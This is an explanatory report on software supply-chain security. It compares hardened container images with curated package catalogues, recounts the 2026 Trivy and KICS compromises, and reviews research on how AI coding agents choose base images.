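The attackers behind the Trivy release added a credential-collecting shell script to Trivy's GitHub action. That script couldn't run in an image without a shell. But they also compiled credential-stealing code into the Trivy program itself, and compiled code can read files and send them elsewhere without a shell.

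A hardened base therefore helps with only part of what an agent can get wrong, and a curated package catalogue covers a different part:

| What the agent chooses | Hardened base image | Curated package catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| A real package or image with a known vulnerability | Removes or patches flaws in the system layer, but not in packages the agent adds | Can supply patched versions of those packages |
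| An invented package name that an attacker has registered | Doesn't stop the installation | Blocks it, unless a fallback fetches it from the public registry |
| A look-alike package | Doesn't stop the installation | Blocks it, with the same exception |
| A malicious release of a genuine package | Doesn't stop the installation, but may hinder malware that needs a shell | Keeps it out if the malicious code isn't in the source the vendor compiles |

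Chainguard says customers of its package catalogue escaped the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 because it builds only from verified source, which those releases lacked. A developer who used Chainguard's Python image but installed LiteLLM from PyPI during the attack could still have received the malware.

The build stage, which keeps its shell and network connection, is even less protected than the finished service. The job that runs it often holds credentials for uploading the result, and a malicious package can steal them before the final image exists. The Trivy attackers focused on build jobs for this reason, and their code searched the job's memory and files for secrets.

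### The Trivy compromise

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not completely. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

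On 19 March, attackers published a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, and pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action at malicious code. Three days later they uploaded two more malicious images to Docker Hub. The release was available for about 3 hours, the altered action for about 12 and the later images for about 10. The action stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

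Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) points out that a scanner would have had no reason to flag the malicious image, because the attackers hadn't exploited a flaw in Trivy's code. The National Vulnerability Database published an entry for the attack late on 23 March, after Aqua had removed the malicious images. So during the attack, an image could steal every credential in a build job without raising the vulnerability count.

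People who referred to Trivy's images by digest were safe. Pinning the Trivy GitHub action to a commit protected users only if the commit dated from 9 April 2025 or later, because earlier versions fetched a second Trivy action by its tag and could run malicious code even when pinned. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of the foundation's projects used the Trivy action in their builds.

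Socket warned that other publishers' images may also have included the malicious program if the publishers rebuilt them automatically during the attack. Vendors of hardened images promise such automatic rebuilds, so their customers' safety depended on the sources the vendors used.

### Does rebuilding remove malicious code or compile it?

Chainguard's system detected the release of Trivy 0.69.4 and built it automatically. The attackers had changed Trivy's official release workflow to download malicious source files during the build, but had not changed the application code. Chainguard's image was clean because it was compiled without that workflow. Chainguard had still withdrawn the image by 20 March because the version number now looked suspicious.

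Docker says its hardened Trivy image was unaffected too, and that its staff locked the builds to prevent an automatic update. Both vendors have an interest in these accounts, but the maintainers' advisory supports them. It lists copies of Trivy built from source as safe, including those from the official recipe in Homebrew, a package manager. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, an early outside investigation, had listed Homebrew among the affected channels. According to the advisory, the only Homebrew source affected was a separate one that Trivy's documentation doesn't mention.

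Here a hardened image protected its users from an actual attack because its vendor had compiled the program independently, not because the image was small. If a vendor had copied the official 0.69.4 program into an image with no shell and few packages, the program would still have stolen credentials.

The attackers also put malicious code in a branch for version 0.70.0 but never released it. Rebuilding from source removes only what somebody adds between the source and the release, so if they had released that version, a system that compiles every new release might have compiled the malware and signed the result with the vendor's own key. Docker's automated review of code changes might have caught it first, but the Trivy attack didn't test that.

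### Trusting the scanner and the catalogue

Companies had installed Trivy to make their supply chains safer, and many had given it wide access. Docker notes that some common setups let the Trivy container control the host's Docker service, and so effectively the whole machine. A scanner needs to read images but rarely needs the credentials to publish them, so a company can run it in a separate job without those credentials. An attacker who compromises the scanner then has less to steal.

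In April 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to replace images of KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for configuration files. The altered program sent its scan results, which often contain secrets, to the attackers. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) says Docker began a review within about half an hour. The replacement images had no matching release in the official source, and their provenance named an unfamiliar repository created the day before.

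Docker argues that the same attack would be much harder against its hardened images, because no outside publisher's credentials can put an image in the catalogue. It also says that getting the image, its packages and its patches from one vendor helps auditors, who receive a single chain of signed records. Both points are fair, but customers then depend on Docker's own build system. The Trivy attackers got in through build automation, and Docker says that its catalogue relies on more than a million regular builds and that it is a target itself.

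Aqua's paid version of Trivy was unaffected by the attack for another reason. Aqua adds changes from the open-source version to it late, and only after a security review. A catalogue could do the same, but its updates would be slower.

### Which base images do agents choose?

A popular base image can reach many users. Kapelinski and colleagues count 11.8 billion downloads of Alpine's image and about 71 billion more downloads of images built on it. But research on how agents choose a base image has mostly focused on getting software to run.

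*RAT* (2026) describes a system that prepares environments for existing code repositories. It prompts a model with the project's README, configuration files and a list of allowed images to choose the best match. The model should prefer a language version and variant on the list. If the project needs a particular version, the model should choose the closest one allowed.

*RepoLaunch* (2026) also has an agent read the repository's files and pick a base image. The system supplies images prepared for each programming language. In its experiments, these images reduced the number of steps and the size of the result but didn't change how often the agent succeeded.

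Neither result shows how often an agent writing a new Dockerfile picks an outdated or needlessly large image. RepoLaunch's finding suggests that a company can prescribe its agents' base images without making the agents fail more often. However, its prepared images contained basic development tools, and an agent may do worse with a runtime image that has no shell.

A company could put hardened images on a list like RAT's, but it would still need to check the finished Dockerfile. The check should cover the last stage as well as the first, because an agent can build in an approved image and then copy the result into an ordinary one.
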